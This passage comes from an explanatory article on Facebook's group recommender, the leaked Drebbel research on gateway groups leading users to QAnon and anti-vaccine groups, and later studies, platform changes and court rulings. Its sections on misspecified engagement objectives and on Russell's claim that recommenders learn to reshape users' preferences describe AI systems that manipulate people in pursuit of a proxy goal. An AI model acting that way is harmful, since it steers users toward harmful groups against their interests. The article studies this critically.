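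Broniatowski and colleagues attribute this to Facebook's design. Anti-vaccine pages link to one another, and a page can also administer a group. Groups and pages post the same links within seconds of each other, so copies survive when Facebook deletes one. Posts that attract reactions spread through users' feeds. The removals disrupted this network, and coordinated link-sharing fell to 41% of the expected level, but new groups reconnected parts that the removals had separated. The researchers' simulation matched the later data best when they assumed that people whose groups disappeared moved to the remaining ones.

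If that is right, Facebook had a reason to act on gateway groups as well as target groups. When Facebook removes an anti-vaccine group, members who still belong to the gateway groups may soon receive a suggestion or an invitation to join another anti-vaccine group.

The removals may still have had an effect, because engagement might have risen much further without them. Vaccines became available in December 2020, only weeks after the baseline period ended, and interest in them would have risen sharply whatever Facebook did. Pro-vaccine groups provide a comparison, but there were only eight of them, and relative to them the increase in anti-vaccine groups was 22% and not statistically significant. For anti-vaccine pages, the data are consistent with anything from a 72% fall in engagement to a 90% rise. The researchers could not see into private groups, and five of the anti-vaccine groups went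 private during the study.

### The disclosure and Facebook's reply

On October 20, 2021, Facebook announced another limit. Alison wrote that it would demote all group posts by members who had broken its rules anywhere on the site. Haugen had already testified to Congress, and within days the consortium was publishing many stories about the leaked documents.

Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of global policy management, rejected the central accusation, telling the Associated Press, "We do not and we have not prioritized engagement over safety," in a report carried by Fortune (2021). That is hard to reconcile with the company's decision to lift its limit on invitations after the 2020 election because the limit had slowed the growth of groups. On vaccines, a spokeswoman told the Associated Press that the documents did not reflect "the considerable progress we have made since that time". This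 claim has some merit, since Facebook did adopt parts of the ranking study and delete large anti-vaccine groups. But the D.C. Office of the Attorney General (2024), which had begun investigating Facebook's claims about vaccine misinformation in June 2021, concluded that the company "did not live up to these assurances".

The documents came out more slowly. Gizmodo had released the nudity note by late October 2021, then worked with outside experts to review and redact others. *We're Making the Facebook Papers Public. Here's Why and How* (2021) explains that Gizmodo was cautious partly because full publication could give criminals and spies a guide to evading Facebook's defences. The separate document about the Drebbel system is in a set on polarization, most of which Cameron and colleagues added in June 2023.

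Harvard opened FBarchive to the public that October. According to GIJN's *Introducing FBarchive*, it contains about 20,000 images from more than 800 documents, which an anonymous source had sent to the university's Public Interest Tech Lab. Latanya Sweeney, who leads the lab, was more forgiving than many of Facebook's critics. She said, "We just don't know how to do moderation at scale."

### Changes since 2024

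In August 2024 Meta (Facebook's parent company, renamed in late 2021) closed CrowdTangle, the tool Broniatowski and colleagues had used to download their data. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, gives approved academic and non-profit researchers access to public posts, but most newsrooms do not qualify. CrowdTangle had never shown which groups Facebook recommended to whom. To check that, outsiders still need users to share what they see, as The Markup's panel did.

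In January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace independent fact-checkers in the United States with Community Notes, which users write and rate. This weakened Facebook's 2020 promise not to recommend groups that repeatedly shared false content, because the company had relied on the fact-checkers' ratings to identify those groups.

Meta also announced that it would recommend more political content, based partly on what each user had liked or viewed. The announcement was about posts in people's feeds, and Meta did not say whether Facebook would suggest political groups again. It is uncertain whether the restrictions on recommending political and health groups still apply in 2026.

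## What the case implies for recommenders that optimize engagement

The usual explanation for why Facebook's recommender led people to QAnon and anti-vaccine groups is that the company gave it a misspecified objective, a measurable goal that stands in for what the designers want but sometimes conflicts with it. Facebook wanted people to find groups they would value, but it could more easily measure whether they joined and took part. None of the leaked research suggests that anyone at the company wanted the recommender to lead people to these groups.

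### The argument from a misspecified objective

The argument has three premises:

- GYSJ favours groups that a user is likely to join.
- Members of certain groups, including some harmless ones, are unusually likely to accept suggestions to join harmful groups.
- Some harmful groups are in the pool from which GYSJ draws its suggestions.

If all three are true, GYSJ will lead some people to harmful groups even if nobody intends it and the software has no information about what the groups discuss. Suppose, in the invented example, that 6% of Late Night Chat's members would join a target group if it were suggested, and 4% would join a gardening group. A recommender that ranks groups by how likely members are to join will suggest the target group first.

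The Drebbel documents most strongly support the premise about memberships, which the researchers' classifier relied on. But the classifier estimated the chance that someone would ever join a target group by any route, which may differ from the chance that they would accept a suggestion to join one. The pool of groups that GYSJ could suggest clearly included harmful ones, because many members of gateway groups had joined target groups through it.

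Facebook's nudity note does not describe how GYSJ ranked its suggestions. The premise about ranking is based on Meta's public description of the feature and Haugen's testimony that Facebook treated busy groups as higher quality. "Unintended" fits the early years better than the later ones, because Facebook knew what its tools were doing after the 2016 presentation on German groups.

Facebook's main remedy was to keep the recommender's objective and exclude harmful groups by labelling them non-recommendable. But a recommender makes the filter's mistakes more harmful. If GYSJ chose groups at random, a harmful group that the filter missed would mostly reach people with no interest in it. Because GYSJ selects groups that each user is likely to join, it shows the harmful group to the people most inclined to accept. The study by Broniatowski and colleagues suggests that those people may include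 former members of groups that Facebook has deleted.

### Russell's stronger claim

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, goes further in *Human Compatible* (2019). He argues that the best strategy for software built to maximize clicks is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". In his view, people with extreme political views are easier to predict, so the software learns to make people extreme. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* quotes the main passage.

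This requires a recommender that accounts for later behaviour. Suppose it can suggest either a gardening group, which 5% of users would join, or a conspiracy group, which 4% would join. It will then make ten more suggestions. Users normally accept 5% of those, but people who have joined the conspiracy group accept 20%. A recommender that counts only the next join picks the gardening group, but one that counts all the joins picks the conspiracy group, because it leads to an average of 0.60 joins per user instead of 0.55.

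Even in this example, the members of the conspiracy group may have discovered something they would always have liked, rather than changed. The forum post draws the same distinction for YouTube, where introducing someone to a new channel can produce many later clicks without changing what the person wants. Its author accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would learn to change people, but doubts that existing ones do, because making people more predictable is hard and the gain would probably be tiny compared with that from showing them what they already like.

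A reply to the post points out that Facebook had experimented with deep reinforcement learning to manage notifications. This technique can reward software for the later consequences of its choices, so it at least makes Russell's mechanism possible. But the published description didn't make clear how far ahead the system planned, and the experiment involved notifications rather than group suggestions.

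The Drebbel documents do not settle the matter either. The nudity note contains nothing about whether Facebook trained GYSJ to increase later joins. A jump in someone's predicted chance after joining a gateway group could fit Russell's claim, but the person may also have had the interest all along. A better test would train one recommender on immediate joins and another on joins over several months, then check whether the second gives up immediate joins in order to change what users accept later.

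A QAnon group can harm its members by changing their beliefs, even if the recommender gains nothing from the change. Russell's claim matters more for the future, because software that plans better would also be better at changing people.

### Whether engagement ranking gives people what they want

Most public experiments have studied feeds, the streams of posts or videos that a platform selects for each user. In the largest, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to study more than 20,000 consenting users on each of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. For three months, a random portion of users saw posts in reverse chronological order instead of the usual ranking. They spent much less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or polarization.

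Guess and colleagues found that the chronological feed showed people more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Bagchi and colleagues objected in *Science* in 2024 that Facebook had introduced temporary emergency measures against election misinformation during the experiment. Those measures reduced misinformation in the algorithmic feeds used for comparison, so Facebook's ordinary ranking might not have looked better than a chronological feed. The objection most directly affects the finding about untrustworthy content, but it also makes the null result for attitudes harder to apply to normal times.

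A smaller study, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), asked Twitter users directly what they wanted. The researchers recruited 806 people in February 2023 and collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based feed would have shown each person, plus the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated the tweets in random order.

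Political tweets in the engagement feed expressed more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings normally vary). Participants liked the engagement feed's tweets slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. Engagement was therefore a poor guide to which political tweets people wanted, though it was a reasonable guide to what they wanted in general.

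Asking people what they want might not solve the problem. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by participants' stated preferences, anger and partisanship fell, but hostile tweets about the other side remained about as common. The improvement came mostly from removing tweets from the other side and tweets attacking the participant's own side. A committed QAnon follower might likewise ask for more QAnon groups.

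Replies may explain part of the gap between what people value and what engagement ranking shows them. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the personal values of 715 American users of X, formerly Twitter, with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their values (average correlation 0.30). The values the algorithm promoted among those posts had a correlation of -0.15 with users' own.

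People's likes and reposts matched their values well, but their replies matched much less well, presumably because people often reply to disagree. X's code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Facebook's 2018 weights had the same weakness, since they also favoured comments heavily. The evidence on replies is thin, though, because it comes from only 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people.

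Joining a group is probably more like following an account than replying to a post. Few people join an anti-vaccine group to argue with it, so GYSJ may have matched users' wishes better than X's feed did. If so, the problem is that the objective leaves out how the groups people want to join later affect them or others.

### Whether ranking changes people

Experiments that change specific content have found clearer effects than the 2020 study. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues built a browser extension that re-ranked the X feeds of 1,256 American users in the summer of 2024. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then for a week moved such posts down for some participants and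 added more of them for others.

People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a scale of 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to roughly three years of change in American partisan feeling, but the margins of error are wide, and the warming could be as small as 0.15 degrees. The researchers found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. If that holds in larger trials, a platform could reduce hostility in its feed without losing much engagement.

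Longer exposure may matter more than a single session. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments on gun control and the minimum wage with 8,883 people. In three experiments, participants chose up to five videos from suggestions that either balanced the two sides or favoured, three to one, the side of the video they had just watched. In the fourth, the researchers assigned people to a sequence that became steadily more extreme or to one that did not.

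The slanted suggestions changed what people watched, but Liu and colleagues could not detect a meaningful change in political attitudes. This is good evidence against the idea that YouTube radicalizes most viewers quickly. But each session lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, and the researchers do not rule out effects from long exposure or on small groups of vulnerable people.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report the most relevant result for Drebbel in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks. Some participants had already been using the algorithm and others had chosen the chronological feed, so the experiment could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and off separately.

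Switching the algorithm on made people's views on policy and current events more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations overall. For example, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who kept the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on these views, although more than three times as many people took part in that comparison. Neither change affected party loyalty or hostility towards the other party.

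Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the accounts people follow explain the difference. Of the people who switched to the algorithm, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch. People who switched the algorithm off did not significantly change whom they followed, so they could keep seeing posts from accounts they had found through it. In a small sample of feeds, people who had switched to the algorithm would have seen 60% more posts from conservative accounts even in chronological order.

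This is persuasive but not conclusive. The researchers did not switch the algorithm on and then off for the same people, so they did not directly observe how long the new follows kept influencing anyone. People who had chosen a chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the survey missed. Still, the result offers a good explanation of why Guess and colleagues found no effect. Their participants had used Meta's algorithms before the experiment, and three months without those algorithms would not undo the connections participants had already made.

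### Why feed experiments may miss what Drebbel studied

Like a follow, a group membership lasts, and it also keeps generating new suggestions and invitations. A gateway group that a user joined in 2019 could still affect that user in 2021, however Facebook ordered their feed.

Averages also hide harm to a small minority. Suppose that GYSJ draws one user in 1,000 into a harmful group, and that the group shifts that user's views by two standard deviations, a huge change. A study of 4,965 people would include about five such users, and the average would move by 0.002 standard deviations. Gauthier and colleagues detected effects roughly fifty times as large. People deep in a conspiracy movement may also be less willing to install researchers' software or answer their surveys, so the study might include fewer than five.

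Counting joins would work better than asking about attitudes. If one user in 1,000 joined a harmful group during a trial, and GYSJ caused a fifth of those joins, a holdout test would need about 350,000 users with the feature and 350,000 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Facebook could easily run such a test, but outsiders could not. The test would still underestimate GYSJ's total effect, because users without the feature would remain in groups they had joined through earlier suggestions.

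### Demand and invitations

People may also reach harmful groups because they want to, in which case the recommender is only a convenient route. Liu and colleagues review several studies of YouTube that support this. Viewers of extreme channels often arrived from other sites and tended to subscribe to the channels already. In a test with automated accounts, an extremist viewing history soon stopped affecting YouTube's suggestions once the account switched to moderate videos. The effect of past choices probably lasts longer in GYSJ, since a group remains a possible seed until the user leaves it.

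In another of those studies, which resembles Drebbel, Ribeiro and colleagues followed nearly six million people who commented on 349 YouTube channels. Those who commented on milder fringe channels were more likely to comment on far-right ones later, so the milder channels may have served as gateways. But the researchers found no direct recommendations from mainstream media to the far-right channels, and their method could not separate the algorithm's influence from people's own interests.

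Invitations were the main route into the Stop the Steal groups, and neither Drebbel's GYSJ comparison nor its one holdout pointed to a large effect from Facebook's own suggestions. Demand and invitations probably explain most of the movement into harmful groups.

However, subscriptions and follows are poor measures of pure demand, because an algorithm can lead people to follow accounts, as the X experiment shows. Similarly, if GYSJ leads someone to a gateway group and another member then invites that person to a QAnon group, Facebook records the second join as the result of an invitation.

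The objection that people already wanted to join these groups is also stronger against Russell's claim than against the argument from a misspecified objective. Russell's claim depends on the software changing what people want. In the second argument, some people already want to join harmful groups, and a recommender will find them and help them join. If most of them would have joined anyway, the recommender did less damage, but nothing in its objective would have stopped it from recommending the groups.

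### What the law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires the largest platforms, including Facebook, to assess each year whether their services create serious risks, for example to public health, elections or fundamental rights. They must consider how their recommenders contribute, take reasonable steps to reduce the risks and pay for independent audits. They must also offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling the user. Research like Drebbel could inform these assessments, but the Act does not specifically require a holdout.

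American law imposes no comparable general duty, and victims have had little success in court. Dylann Roof, a white supremacist, murdered nine people at a Black church in Charleston in 2015. The daughter of one victim sued, alleging that Facebook's algorithms had helped radicalize him. In *M.P. v. Meta Platforms Inc* (Keenan, 2025), a federal appeals court rejected the claims under Section 230, a 1996 law that protects platforms from liability for publishing what other people post. The court held that arranging posts to increase engagement was part of publishing, much like a newspaper editor's choice of what to put on the front page. It also found that the complaint did not plausibly connect Roof's use of Facebook to the murders.

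The court left open whether Section 230 covers "Groups You Should Join", because the complaint did not allege that Roof had joined a particular hate group through the feature. Judge Rushing, who dissented in part, would have let the negligence claims about group recommendations continue. Rushing considered telling someone "You Should Join" a group to be Facebook's own speech, and also cited the 64% figure from Facebook's 2016 presentation, which the complaint included.

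The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2025, as Claims Journal (2025) reported. Another appeals court had disagreed in 2024, ruling in *Anderson v. TikTok* that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech and that Section 230 did not protect them. TikTok then abandoned its appeal to the Supreme Court, according to the law professor Eric Goldman in *Section 230 Still Works in the Fourth Circuit (For Now)*, so the disagreement between the two courts remained. Even where Section 230 does not apply, someone suing for negligence over a group suggestion would have to show that the suggestion caused the harm.
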